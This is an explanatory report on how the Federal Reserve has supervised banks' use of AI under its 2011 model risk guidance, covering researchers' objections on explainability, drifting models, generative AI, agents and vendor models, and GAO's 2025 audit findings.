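# Outside Assessments of How the Federal Reserve Supervises Banks' Use of AI

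## The 2011 guidance and how the Federal Reserve applied it to AI

The Federal Reserve (the Fed) is the central bank of the United States and one of the country's bank supervisors. Its staff inspect banks, rate them and tell them what to fix. Banks now use AI to flag suspicious payments, decide who gets a loan, answer customers and forecast losses. Until April 2026, the Fed oversaw these systems mainly through general guidance on managing the risks of models, which it issued in April 2011 and which doesn't mention AI. Several groups outside the Fed have assessed how well that worked, including academic researchers, members of Congress, state officials and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. As background to their arguments, this section explains what the 2011 guidance expected of banks and what examiners could do with it.

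### Who supervises which bank

Which agency supervises a bank depends mostly on the bank's charter. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Fed supervises state-chartered banks that have chosen to join the Federal Reserve System, along with the holding companies that own banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) charters and supervises national banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits and supervises insured state banks that have not joined the System. The National Credit Union Administration (NCUA) supervises credit unions.

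A large banking group can therefore answer to two agencies, with the OCC examining the national bank that makes the loans and the Fed supervising the parent company. If the bank has more than $10 billion in assets, a third agency, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), examines its compliance with the federal consumer finance laws.

### Examinations, formal notices and guidance

An examination is a periodic inspection of a bank's finances, controls and management. On-site examinations take place every 12 months, or every 18 for banks that qualify, and a 2026 rule may move nearly 200 more banks to the longer cycle, according to Law360's *Regulators Expand Examination Cycle For More Banks*. Fed officials told GAO that they would typically review a bank's AI as part of a wider examination of safety and soundness, information technology or legal compliance, if their risk-based planning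 had identified the AI as relevant.

When examiners want a bank to correct something, they usually issue a "matter requiring attention", a formal notice that stops short of an enforcement action. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Considerations for the Communication of Supervisory Findings*, a policy issued in June 2013, sets out the procedure. Examiners write to the bank's board of directors, stating in fixed wording what the board or the bank "is required to" do, and set a timeframe. The board replies in writing with its plan. The notice typically stays open until examiners have confirmed that the problem is fixed. If the bank is slow to act, they can raise the notice to a "matter requiring immediate attention" or consider enforcement, and the number of notices counts towards the bank's rating. Before 2013 examiners could also record milder "observations", but the policy's covering letter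 abolished that category, so examiners who expected a bank to act had to issue one of the two formal notices.

Supervisory guidance describes what a regulator regards as good practice and does not have the force of law. The Fed wrote this limit into a regulation that binds its own staff, *Role of Supervisory Guidance* (2021). Examiners may not issue a matter requiring attention for "non-compliance" with guidance, and the Fed will not bring an enforcement action on that ground. Examiners may, however, cite guidance in writing as an example of safe and sound conduct.

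This distinction matters less in practice than it seems to. An examiner could not write that a bank had breached the 2011 guidance, but could write that the bank was approving loans with a model that nobody independent had checked, that this could harm its soundness, and that the 2011 guidance describes a proper check. The bank's managers would then have a deadline to fix the problem, as they would for a breach.

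Banks had hoped for a tighter limit, and in a 2018 petition the industry asked the agencies to reserve these notices for violations of law and demonstrably unsafe practices. The Federal Reserve declined because it wanted examiners to catch deficient practices before they turned into violations. It also refused to treat the examples in guidance as a safe harbour, so a bank that followed them could still face criticism. Two public interest groups made the opposite objection. One argued that the rule would signal to banks that they were freer to ignore guidance, and the Fed replied that guidance would keep its role in supervision.

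The standard for issuing a notice was hard for outsiders to see. The law firm Morgan Lewis explains in *OCC, FDIC Finalize New Bank Supervision Standards* (2026) that notices have long been the agencies' primary tool for flagging deficient practices, but that each agency applied its own, often unpublished, standards. The OCC and FDIC have since adopted a standard close to the one the petition wanted. Since 2 November 2026, their examiners may issue a notice only for a practice that has caused or is likely to cause material financial harm, or that breaks a banking law, according to the law firm Orrick (2026). The OCC (2026) expects examiners to put material financial risks ahead of concerns about policies, process and documentation, which make up much of model oversight.

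The Fed did not join that rule. In 2026 it revised its own operating principles, which now explain in more detail when a notice is appropriate and set a substantially higher standard for enforcement actions over unsafe practices, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Federal Reserve Board Clarifies and Amplifies Supervisory Operating Principles* (2026).

### What the 2011 guidance expected of a bank

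The Federal Reserve and OCC issued the 21-page *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* in 2011. The Fed sent it out as SR 11-7, and the FDIC adopted it in 2017. According to the covering letter, the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), it applied to every banking organisation the Fed supervised, though a small bank with a few simple models could do much less than a large one. Earlier guidance had concentrated on validation, meaning checks by people independent of a model's developers that it works as intended. The 2011 guidance covered a model's whole life, in three areas: development and use, validation, and governance.

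The two agencies defined a model as a quantitative method that "applies statistical, economic, financial, or mathematical theories, techniques, and assumptions" to turn input data into quantitative estimates. The inputs could be based partly or wholly on expert judgment, as long as the output was quantitative.

Model risk is the chance of loss or harm because a model is wrong or because someone uses it wrongly. A model may contain errors in its mathematics, data or code. A sound model may also cause harm if a bank uses it outside the setting its developers built it for. The agencies wanted banks to assess this risk for each model and across all their models together, since several models may share the same data or the same mistaken assumption.

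Suppose a state-chartered bank under Fed supervision builds a tool to score applicants for personal loans. The tool estimates each applicant's probability of default from their income, debts and payment history, and the bank refuses applicants whose probability is above a cut-off. The tool is a model under the 2011 definition, whether it is a simple regression or a machine-learning system made of thousands of decision trees.

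**Development and use.** The developers begin with a written statement of purpose. They document the method, explain its merits and limits, and compare it with alternatives. They also have to show that the data suit that purpose. If the bank trained the model only on borrowers from prosperous years, the data may not represent the people who will apply in a recession, and the developers should record that for the model's users. They then test the model's accuracy, stability and response to extreme inputs to find where it stops being reliable.

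Loan officers who use the scores can also criticise them, but the agencies warned banks not to rely too heavily on this criticism because users seldom challenge a result that benefits them.

**Validation** is a check of the model, before the bank uses it, by people who did not build it, will not use it, and have no stake in the result. The agencies called the underlying principle "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get a model changed. These people need the incentive and competence to find fault, and enough influence inside the bank that someone acts on what they find. If they find significant deficiencies, the bank should not use the model, or should use it only under very tight constraints, until it has resolved them.

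Validation has three parts. One is the evaluation of *conceptual soundness*, in which validators judge whether the model's design makes sense. They read the documentation, question the choice of variables and run a sensitivity analysis, in which they change an input slightly and watch the output. If a one per cent rise in an applicant's income moves the estimated probability of default from 4 to 12 per cent, the model is probably unstable. They also vary several inputs together to look for unexpected interactions.

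*Ongoing monitoring* starts when the model goes into use. Staff check that the data feeds remain accurate and that nobody has altered the code without approval. They track overrides, the cases in which a loan officer sets the score aside. If overrides are frequent, or if they consistently produce better results than the model, the model probably needs revision. Staff also compare the model with a benchmark, such as a vendor's model or data from a credit bureau. The agencies cautioned that a gap does not prove the model is wrong, since the benchmark is only another prediction, and that a close match can give false comfort.

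*Outcomes analysis* compares predictions with what borrowers did. One test, rank-ordering, checks whether applicants whom the model scored as riskier defaulted more often. Another checks the accuracy of the probabilities through back-testing, which compares forecasts with outcomes from a period that the developers did not use to build the model. Suppose the model gave 2,000 borrowers a 3 per cent chance of default. The bank should expect about 60 defaults and, if defaults are independent of one another, between roughly 45 and 75 in 95 cases out of 100. In a recession defaults are not independent, so the true range is wider. If 90 borrowers default, the bank has to find out whether the model omits an important factor, whether its form is wrong, or whether the result was chance. Loans take years to go bad, so the agencies also wanted "early warning" measures beginning soon after launch. Missed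 payments in the first few months would be one. The bank reviews the model at least once a year and validates any material change.

**Governance.** The board of directors sets the bank's overall approach and its tolerance for model risk, and senior managers carry it out. An owner in the lending business is responsible for the scoring model's performance, and control staff can restrict its use. Internal audit checks that the whole process works but does not redo the validation. The bank also lists the model in a firm-wide inventory, which records its purpose, inputs and restrictions, the people responsible for it, the dates of past and planned validations, and how long the bank expects it to remain valid. The documentation has to be detailed enough for someone unfamiliar with the model to understand how it operates and where it fails.

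Many banks would buy such a model instead of building one. The agencies applied the same principles to purchased models, with some allowance for what a buyer cannot see. The bank should get evidence from the vendor of how the model was developed, along with test results and a clear account of the model's limits. If the vendor keeps the code secret, the bank relies more on sensitivity analysis and benchmarking, and it regularly compares the model's results with outcomes for its own borrowers. It also needs a plan in case the vendor withdraws the product or goes out of business.

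### How the guidance came to cover AI

The 2011 guidance's definition of a model already covered machine-learning credit models, which use statistical techniques to turn data into a number, so the agencies did not have to amend the guidance to include them. Fed, OCC and FDIC officials told GAO that existing laws and guidance generally apply to what a bank does whether or not it uses AI, and they named the guidance on model risk and on third-party suppliers as relevant. Citing the Congressional Research Service, GAO notes that lending laws apply whether a lender uses pencil and paper or an AI model.

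This position has the clear advantage that a bank cannot escape scrutiny by switching to a newer technique. But it establishes only that the guidance applies, not whether a validator can carry out its steps on an AI model. In 2021 the agencies asked the public about that question. The Federal Reserve announced the joint request for information on 29 March in *Agencies seek wide range of views* (2021). Two days later, the Federal Reserve (2021) adopted its rule confirming that guidance does not bind banks.

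The OCC, Federal Reserve, FDIC, CFPB and NCUA's *Request for Information and Comment on Financial Institutions’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* contains 17 questions. Its appendix lists the 2011 guidance among the texts that may be relevant to AI, and the agencies noted there that some laws apply to any tool a bank employs. They also wrote that many of AI's risks, such as process failures, cyber threats and model risk, are not unique to it. They did single out three features as particular challenges, and each bears on a step that the scoring model went through above:

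- **Explainability**, or how a system uses inputs to produce outputs. Validators can read the weight of each variable in a simple regression, but not in a system of thousands of trees, which makes conceptual soundness harder to judge. The agencies asked how banks use "post-hoc" methods, which interpret a model's outputs instead of its design, and what the limits of those methods are.
- **Heavier use of data.** An AI system often finds patterns in its training data without human context, so it can reproduce or amplify any bias or gap in them. The agencies asked how banks control data quality, and also about overfitting, in which a model learns quirks of its training data that do not hold for the wider population.
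- **Dynamic updating.** Some systems keep changing as new data arrive. A scoring model that retrains itself on each month's loans may drift away from the version that the validators approved, and the performance thresholds that the bank set at the start may lose their meaning.

Other questions dealt with cybersecurity, small banks and purchased AI. Five of the 17 questions concerned fair lending. One asked how far the principles of model risk management "aid or inhibit" checking whether AI credit decisions comply with fair lending laws, which was close to asking whether the agencies' own guidance made such checks harder. Another concerned the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which requires a lender to tell refused applicants either the principal reasons for the refusal or that they have the right to request them. The agencies asked how a lender identifies those reasons when an AI system made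 the assessment, and whether the existing regulation was clear enough.

The agencies extended the comment deadline from 1 June to 1 July 2021, according to the FDIC (2021). GAO reported in May 2025, almost four years after comments closed, that Fed officials were still considering whether banks needed further policy steps or clarification, and that the 2011 guidance remained in place.

On 17 April 2026, the Fed, OCC and FDIC withdrew the 2011 guidance and replaced it with the text that the Fed issued as *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks in several steps with limited human direction.

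## Researchers' objections to using the 2011 guidance for AI

For several years before the agencies withdrew the 2011 guidance, researchers argued about whether banks could follow its steps for AI systems. Most accepted its principles but doubted particular steps, which assume, for example, that a person can follow the model's reasoning or that the model stays the same after approval. These assumptions often don't hold for newer AI. The evidence is best for credit models and much weaker for chatbots and agents.

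### Explaining what a model does

The 2011 guidance doesn't mention explainability, but validators can hardly judge a model's conceptual soundness without it. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025), in *Managing explanations*, a paper from the Bank for International Settlements' Financial Stability Institute, argue that complex AI models would have trouble meeting this kind of requirement. In a deep neural network, thousands of parameters interact in non-linear ways, and nobody can conclusively trace the output to particular inputs. They add that matching scrutiny to risk creates a problem, because an opaque model in an important job gets a high risk rating, and the bank must then explain it most fully even though it is among the hardest to explain.

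The usual reply is that a bank can explain such a model without examining its internal workings. SHAP estimates how much each input contributed to a prediction by comparing predictions with and without it. LIME fits a simpler model to slightly altered copies of a single case. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues write that an explanation produced by these methods may misdescribe what the model did or change sharply after a tiny change in the input, and that there is no accepted way to check that it is correct.

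The Bank of England paper *Deep learning model fragility and implications for financial stability and regulation* compared deep learning models trained on the same data with only minor settings changed, such as the random seed. The models made similar predictions but produced different explanations, so the explanation a validator sees for any one model would partly depend on arbitrary settings. Simpler, interpretable models were about as accurate, and their explanations stayed stable. Where this is true, a bank can avoid the problem by using the simpler model.

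FinRegLab, a nonprofit research centre, and two Stanford business school professors ran the most thorough test of explanation tools on credit models. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner and Spiess, 2023) describes how they tried products from seven companies, and several open-source tools, on models built from a credit bureau's records. The models included a logistic regression with 44 inputs and complex models that could use more than 600. Each tool identified the ten inputs that mattered most to a model overall. The researchers then changed those ten in the direction that should make applicants look safer, and measured how far the predicted chance of default fell. If a tool works well, changing its ten inputs should lower the prediction more than changing either ten random inputs or the ten inputs most closely correlated with its choices.

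Of the 16 answers based on SHAP, 14 beat both benchmarks. Other methods did worse. On the complex neural network, only one of three answers beat both benchmarks when the method was to shuffle an input's values and measure how much the model's errors grew.

Two tools typically shared about seven of their ten top inputs on simple models, but only about two on complex ones. Much of this gap came from near-duplicates. For example, one tool might list mortgage payments 30 days late and another those 60 days late. When the researchers grouped inputs by type of credit information, the overlap on complex models rose above five, and to eight among the SHAP tools.

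This is encouraging for ordinary credit models, within limits that Blattner and Spiess acknowledge. Nobody knows the true explanation of a complex model, so they could only compare tools with one another and with the benchmarks. Their models had also gone through far less revision than a lender's would. (JPMorgan Chase was among the project's funders.)

The experiment also doesn't settle the main dispute. FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) reports that some firms plot the main relationships in a model and argue that no single input matters much when there are thousands. Others doubt that a bank can show conceptual soundness if its reviewers cannot document and understand every relationship. A tool that identifies which inputs affect a prediction doesn't show whether those relationships make economic sense.

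How much explanation to demand is partly a policy choice. Under the OCC's 2021 examination handbook, which updated the 2011 approach for AI, a model's explainability should be appropriate to its use. *Recommendations for Financial Regulatory Agencies To Take Further Action on AI*, a fact sheet by Phillips and Conner for the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, proposes a stricter requirement that AI in banks' capital, investment and risk models be explainable to both experts and laypeople. Taken literally, that would probably exclude most complex models, since Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite research suggesting that people can follow only about seven rules at once.

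### Models that change after approval

*Recursive Governance* (2026), a paper on monitoring AI agents, describes traditional validation as "a point-in-time exercise" and updates to the model inventory as periodic and manual. Agents change more often than that. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) says an agent can change when someone updates the underlying model, adds a tool or alters the agent's credentials, or when the environment around it shifts. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues add that although some guidelines prescribe a process for model changes, it is unclear what counts as a change when a system updates itself as data arrive.

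The first of these points is overstated as a criticism of the 2011 guidance. Banks had to monitor a model for as long as they used it and validate material changes. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) lists this continuous checking as one of the three pillars of traditional model risk management. The objection is also weaker for credit models than for agents because, according to FinRegLab, lenders limit how far their machine-learning models may update themselves.

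Explanation tools may even help with drift. Blattner and Spiess applied models built on 2012 data to applicants from 2010 and 2015, then tested whether the tools could identify which inputs accounted for the changes in predictions and accuracy. The tools that had done well in the earlier test could do so, and approaches that used a sample of the new data did no better.

The main difficulty is speed, because an annual review is of little use for a system that changes every week, and a manual process cannot keep up. *Towards Self-Regulating AI* (Kurshan, Shen and Chen, 2020) proposed automating more of the work by building monitoring and mitigation into the system that runs the model. This would catch a fall in measured performance, but someone would still have to decide in advance which changes are large enough to send the model back to the validators.

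### Text with no single right answer

Outcomes analysis suits loans because a borrower either repays or doesn't, but a summary of a customer's complaint has no equivalent result. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite Singapore's financial regulator, which noted that for some newer uses of generative AI it may be hard to find a correct answer to test against.

In *Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions* (Bhattacharyya, Yu and colleagues, 2025), seven Wells Fargo employees, writing in their own names, make the most detailed case that the 2011 framework works for generative AI. They have testers ask several narrow questions instead of checking each output against a single right answer. For a summary, testers ask whether it covers the key points, misstates any facts and reads well. For a system that looks up documents before it answers, they ask how many of its statements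 the documents support, whether the answer addresses the query, and whether the system found the relevant text.

Having people score all this would be too expensive, so the paper suggests automated scoring, sometimes with a second language model as the judge. The judge also makes mistakes, so staff have to score a sample by hand to find its margin of error. Another check is to ask the model being tested the same question several times and treat disagreement between the answers as a sign that it is making things up, although a model that gives the same wrong answer every time would pass. Randomness is also a problem because the same question can produce different text. When testers cannot reproduce an answer exactly, they can measure how much its meaning varies.

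These methods are workable, but they give weaker evidence than a loan portfolio, which provides a record of defaults that the bank does not control. The bank's own reviewers ultimately judge the quality of text, so their independence and competence matter even more than under the original guidance.

### Models that a bank rents

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, in which half the respondents only partly understood the AI they used because other firms had supplied the models. Vendors may refuse to say how a model works or how they trained it, and financial firms generally cannot afford to train a large language model themselves. Bhattacharyya and colleagues, who are otherwise optimistic, concede that it is "virtually impossible" to test the integrity of such a model's training data. Because a bank cannot remove biases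 from those data either, they propose that it filter the model's output.

Under the 2011 guidance, banks were to rely more on sensitivity analysis and benchmarking when vendors kept details of their models secret. Japan's regulator likewise accepts validation based on the best available information. By contrast, the central bank of the United Arab Emirates says a firm must not consider a supplier's model fit for purpose unless it fully understands the model. Applying that rule to language models would probably amount to banning them.

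The American answer is more practical, but it works much better for a credit-scoring model than for a chatbot. A validator can vary a credit-scoring model's few dozen numerical inputs one by one and cover a good part of the inputs the model will receive. A chatbot can receive any text, so even a large test covers only a small part of its possible inputs.

The burden is heaviest for small banks, which depend most on vendors and have the fewest people to check them. People consulted by FinRegLab suggested that federal agencies could supervise more vendors directly, or that someone could set up a certification programme. Phillips and Conner would let examiners inspect source code and the procedures for acquiring data. The data procedures would help with questions about bias. Source code would help less with a language model, whose behaviour depends on billions of trained parameters. Pérez-Cruz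 and colleagues note that even when a developer publishes those parameters, the model's behaviour remains hard to predict.

### Agents that act

Under the 2011 guidance, a model had to produce quantitative estimates. *Recursive Governance* argues that AI agents do not fit this definition. An agent works in repeated steps, calls outside tools and hands tasks to other agents, and it may act differently when given the same instructions. It also writes to databases, executes trades and sends messages to customers. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025) argues more broadly that traditional model risk management struggles with the complexity, unpredictability and opacity of very large models.

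A bank could dispute whether a language model produces "quantitative estimates", as the 2011 guidance's definition of a model requires. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text, and these probabilities are quantitative estimates, but customers and managers don't use them that way. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* makes a better argument, which doesn't depend on the definition. It holds that model risk management should apply wherever a firm relies on a model for an important decision and bears the consequences of its errors, which clearly includes agents. On this view, the guidance's principles still apply in modified form, including the rule that a bank should check a model more intensively when more depends on it.

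That settles whether a bank should validate an agent, but not how. According to the same work, analysts will generally be unable to list an agent's dangerous scenarios in advance, which makes tests hard to design. *Model Validation of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) proposes separately validating the agent's beliefs about its situation, its forecasts and its policy for choosing actions.

The Wells Fargo paper is less useful for AI agents than it first appears. One of its controls requires an expert to review every output before anyone bases a decision on it, so no output goes directly into an automated process. That is sensible for a tool that drafts memos, but banks usually buy agents to remove this review.

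### An illustration: a customer-service agent

A hypothetical bank rents a language model and builds an agent that answers questions about credit cards. The agent looks up the bank's policies, writes a reply, and can refund a late fee of up to $40 without anyone's approval. The bank treats the agent as a model and applies the three parts of validation.

**Ongoing monitoring** still works, though the bank has to do more of it. Staff log every conversation and count how often employees reverse one of the agent's refunds, much as they would count overrides of a credit score. To catch unannounced updates by the vendor, they ask the agent the same 500 test questions every night. If it normally gets 480 right, chance alone will usually move the score by no more than about nine. If the score falls to 465, something has probably changed.

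**Outcomes analysis** needs adapting. Refunds are easy, because staff can compare each one with the bank's fee policy. For the written replies, a second language model judges whether the policy documents support what the agent wrote, and it flags 5 per cent of replies as unsupported. Staff then check a sample by hand. They find that the judge catches 80 per cent of the bad replies but also flags 2 per cent of the good ones. If *p* is the true share of bad replies, then

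0.80*p* + 0.02(1 − *p*) = 0.05

and *p* is about 3.8 per cent. The result depends heavily on the hand-checked sample. If the judge really catches only 60 per cent of bad replies, the true share is about 5.2 per cent.

**Conceptual soundness** cannot be established for the rented model, but validators can still check the parts around it. They can review the agent's instructions, its documents and the refund limit, trace a statement in a reply to its source, and ask whether an ordinary search page would work as well, a comparison that Bhattacharyya and colleagues recommend. But they cannot inspect the training data or explain why the model applies the fee policy in one conversation and makes an exception for a persistent customer in another. Bhattacharyya and colleagues suspect that explaining a generative model's overall behaviour may require "a paradigm shift" in what counts as an explanation.

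The bank could still deploy the agent under the 2011 guidance, which allowed a model with significant deficiencies to operate under very tight constraints. The bank might keep the $40 limit, send disputes to employees and install an automatic cut-off. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues similarly suggest that regulators could let a bank use a complex model that falls somewhat short on explainability if it clearly outperforms simpler ones and the bank adds frequent stability tests, human oversight and "circuit breakers" that halt the model in extreme conditions. This seems reasonable for small refunds but would be much harder to defend for an agent that approves mortgages.

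### Many banks relying on one model

Even a perfect validation of that agent would not reveal that nine other banks had rented the same language model. Gensler and Bailey (2020) argued in *Deep Learning and Financial Stability* that wide adoption of deep learning could make financial firms more uniform and more interconnected, and that existing regulation would probably fall short. Both were then at MIT, and Gary Gensler later became chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Their risk factors, as quoted in Institutional Investor's *SEC's AI-Driven Market Risk Worries*, include "monocultures of model design" and reliance on companies that sell AI as a service.

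Checks at each bank would miss the risk that models fail at many banks at once. Suppose ten banks each use a model with a 2 per cent chance of failing badly in a given year. If the models fail independently, the chance that five or more fail in the same year is less than one in a million. If all ten banks use the same model and it fails for all of them at once, that chance is 2 per cent. Each bank's validators would report 2 per cent in both cases. The 2011 guidance did ask a bank to consider errors common to several of its own models, but no bank can see what its competitors use.

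One reply is that careful management at each firm also protects the system. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that monitors the financial system, wrote in 2026 that managing AI's risks well will help minimise risks to financial stability. Careful management does help, since a shared model that fails less often is a smaller danger, but it doesn't make the banks any less alike.

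Other remedies need action by regulators. Axios' *AI will be at the center of the next financial crisis* (2023) describes making firms hold more capital when they use AI and checking AI results against a simpler linear model. Phillips and Conner want banks to have at least five interchangeable suppliers of AI software, and would consider designating major suppliers as systemically important. Gensler and Bailey presented their argument as a hypothesis about a future stage of adoption, so it supports watching for concentration more strongly than it supports any one of these measures.

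### The complaint that the guidance slowed useful AI

Banks' trade groups argued nearly the opposite. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, told the White House science office that outdated supervisory frameworks were delaying AI tools for fraud detection and cybersecurity, according to FindKnowDo's *Bank Policy Institute Says AI Oversight Requires "Calibrated Regulatory Approach"*. PYMNTS's *AI Regulatory Reform Gets Closer Ties to Banking Innovation* reported the same appeal in October 2025. The Consumer Bankers Association (2025), another trade group, made a milder request that month, asking the government to clarify how existing guidance on model risk and suppliers applied to AI, to encourage wider adoption.

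These groups represent the firms that pay for compliance, but others share their concern. Blattner and Spiess write that many lenders had hesitated to adopt machine learning, or had adopted it in forms that limit its value, because they were unsure whether they could trust the models and satisfy regulators. FinRegLab thought that unclear or very complex expectations might discourage smaller lenders in particular. It also considered the guidance flexible enough to be useful already, but reported that many people it consulted wanted it updated. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, writing from the regulators' side, accept that overly strict demands for explanation could block valuable innovation. Delaying adoption hurts customers if a better model would have caught more fraud or approved more people who could repay.

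Automation may eventually make validation cheaper, and developers are already building agents to do it. *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* (2026) warns against crediting the agents with too much of the saving. If a bank compares an agent with a manual process, part of the improvement may come from digitised records and ordinary automated tests, which the bank could have had without the agent.

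The Bank Policy Institute called for the repeal of the 2011 guidance. Senior model risk executives at US banks opposed the idea, according to Risk.net's *BPI says SR 11-7 should go; bank model risk chiefs say 'no'*. They wanted supervisors and auditors to treat models consistently.

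## GAO's May 2025 report

From November 2023 to May 2025, GAO audited how federal regulators oversee financial firms' use of AI. It published the results on 19 May 2025. The Dodd-Frank Act, which overhauled US financial regulation after the 2008 crisis, requires GAO to report on financial regulation every year, and members of Congress had been asking about AI.

GAO concluded that the banking agencies' guidance on model risk generally matched a recognised standard for AI, and it made no new recommendation to the Fed. It directed its criticism at the NCUA, which supervises credit unions. But GAO based its favourable conclusion on a comparison of documents, and the audit produced much less evidence about what the Fed's examiners do in practice.

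### What the audit covered

GAO looked at seven regulators: the Fed, the OCC, the FDIC, the NCUA, the CFPB, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. It asked what benefits and risks AI brings to finance, how the regulators oversee it, and how they use it themselves.

GAO read laws, guidance and examination manuals, and interviewed officials at all seven agencies. It also consulted 21 outside organisations, including industry groups, consumer advocates, researchers and technology providers. Only four of the 21 were banks or credit unions, and GAO cautions against generalising from the interviews, so they can't show how banks in general experience a Fed examination.

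The audit left out state and local law, criminals' use of AI for fraud, and AI in the housing and mortgage markets, which GAO was studying separately. The last omission is a big gap because a mortgage is the largest loan most households ever take out.

When GAO did its work, most of the AI it found in finance was machine learning, and firms were using generative AI in more limited ways, generally to make employees more productive. One regional institution was piloting a chatbot that answered its employees' questions about internal policies. Representatives of a large bank said that false but convincing answers were a key reason banks did not use generative AI in credit decisions. The report doesn't discuss AI agents, so its findings are most useful for the machine-learning models that banks already relied on.

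### How GAO tested the guidance

For its yardstick, GAO used the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal standards agency, published in January 2023. The framework is voluntary and applies to any industry. It groups good practices under four functions:

- **Govern:** an organisation builds a culture of managing risk.
- **Map:** it works out the setting in which it will use an AI system, and what could go wrong there.
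- **Measure:** it assesses those risks and tracks them.
- **Manage:** it decides which risks matter most and acts on them.

The functions contain 19 categories of practice and 72 subcategories, and a subcategory typically has several parts.

The auditors turned each practice into yes-or-no questions. For each practice, one analyst then scored each banking agency's model risk guidance "yes" if it reflected every element, "partial" if it reflected some, and "no" if it reflected none. A second analyst independently reviewed the scores, and the two discussed disagreements before settling on a final score. GAO tested only the guidance on model risk because the agencies had identified it as key to reviewing banks' use of AI.

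Suppose one practice has four elements: a bank should explain a model, validate it, document it, and interpret its output in context. The 2011 guidance covers validation and documentation at length but doesn't mention explainability, so an analyst would probably score it "partial". Guidance that covered only one of the four elements would get the same score.

GAO found that the principles in all three banking agencies' guidance "generally align" with NIST's practices. It cited as examples the emphasis on understanding and documenting what a model can do, and on ongoing monitoring and periodic review.

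This is a sensible way to look for gaps in a document, and the second analyst makes the result less likely to reflect one person's reading. But GAO describes the scoring without printing the scores, so it is hard to know what "generally" means. The word would fit 50 "yes" scores out of 72, with 15 "partial" and seven "no". It might also fit a much weaker result of 25 "yes", 40 "partial" and seven "no". Readers also can't see which practices the guidance lacked. A missing practice isn't always a fault, because NIST doesn't expect every user of AI to adopt all of them, but some gaps would matter far more than others to a lender.

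The agreement across the three agencies adds little evidence, because all three used the 2011 guidance and the analyst largely scored the same text three times.

A more serious limit is that the test checked whether the guidance includes a practice, while researchers mostly doubted whether a bank can apply that practice to an AI system. Guidance that calls for independent validation can earn a "yes" even if nobody knows how to properly validate a language model that a bank rents. GAO was aware of such difficulties and noted that developments in AI may warrant updates to the guidance.

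### What examiners had done

Officials at most of the seven agencies told GAO that their existing legal powers were generally sufficient to supervise AI for now. Several industry groups and financial firms broadly agreed, though some wanted clearer guidance, for example on how much explanation regulators expect and how expectations vary with a system's risk.

GAO's report contains little evidence about the Fed's own supervision. Fed officials said they had carried out thematic reviews, which look at one subject across several institutions, to learn how firms were using AI and managing its risks. GAO doesn't report how many banks these reviews covered, when they took place or what they found. GAO adds in a footnote that the Fed and OCC had each written internal documents to help examiners identify and assess banks' AI, including an overview of effective risk management practices. Because these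 documents are internal, outsiders can't check whether they fill some of the gaps in the public guidance.

The OCC gave much more detail. It reviewed AI at seven large banks between 2019 and 2023. According to GAO, many of them had satisfactory risk management for their AI and machine-learning models, but the OCC also found two weaknesses.

When rating the risk of their models, some banks did not explicitly account for what is distinctive about AI, and some rated their AI models as low risk. Models with a low rating can be evaluated less often and governed less strictly. The banks had reasons for these ratings, but the OCC recommended that they also consider reputational, compliance and operational risks.

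This is probably the audit's most useful finding about supervision. The 2011 guidance tied the amount of checking to a model's importance and risk, so a bank that underrated an AI model could follow its own procedures and still check the model too little. For instance, a bank that thinks only about loan losses might consider a customer-service chatbot low-risk, even though the chatbot could mislead thousands of customers about fees.

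The other weakness was that all seven banks provided only limited information about their efforts to evaluate bias and fair lending problems in AI. GAO doesn't make clear whether the banks had done little of this work or had reported little of what they did. The OCC planned to keep looking into the issue.

The OCC issued no matters requiring attention in this review and instead gave the banks observations and recommendations. However, it told GAO that it had issued 17 such notices related to AI since fiscal year 2020, roughly three a year across all the banks it supervises.

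GAO gives no comparable number for the Fed. The number may not be zero, since GAO presented its figures only as examples. Without a count, outsiders can't tell whether Fed examiners often found fault with banks' AI or hardly looked at it. The OCC's figure is also ambiguous, because 17 notices could reflect good practice at banks or light scrutiny by examiners.

GAO read documents and took officials' accounts of what their agencies did. That evidence shows that the Fed had guidance and some AI-focused activity, but not that the supervision was effective. Measuring how well examiners oversee AI would require different work, such as taking a sample of examinations, comparing the AI models in each bank's inventory with the ones examiners looked at, and checking whether examiners had missed problems that surfaced later. GAO describes no work of this kind.

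The report covers the Fed's own use of AI in somewhat more detail. Examiners use it to search a bank's examination documents, which staff previously reviewed by hand. There are usually from 100 to more than 1,000 of these documents. Fed officials told GAO that this had made examiners more productive. None of the seven regulators was using generative AI for supervision, though the Fed was exploring it. Better search helps an examiner find the validation report for a credit model, but the examiner still has to be able to judge the quality of the validation.

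### Whether the agencies have the right staff

In September 2023, GAO recommended that the Fed, OCC, FDIC, NCUA and CFPB improve workforce planning in the offices that oversee financial technology, including AI, or make policy on it. Workforce planning means identifying which skills an office will need, comparing them with the skills it has, and hiring or training people to close the gap.

The NCUA agreed with the recommendation. The Fed and the other three agencies neither agreed nor disagreed, but indicated that they would act on it. The 2025 report makes no new recommendation to the Fed, but it records that none of the five had addressed this older one as of June 2024.

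By 2025 the agencies were training their supervisory staff in AI, and some courses covered generative AI. Michael Clements, who led the audit, said in GAO's podcast *The Financial Sector is Increasing Its Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that regulators needed to "up their game" in managing personnel for financial technology, and that the agencies were working on training. Courses help, but an agency can't learn from them how many specialists it needs or whether it has them.

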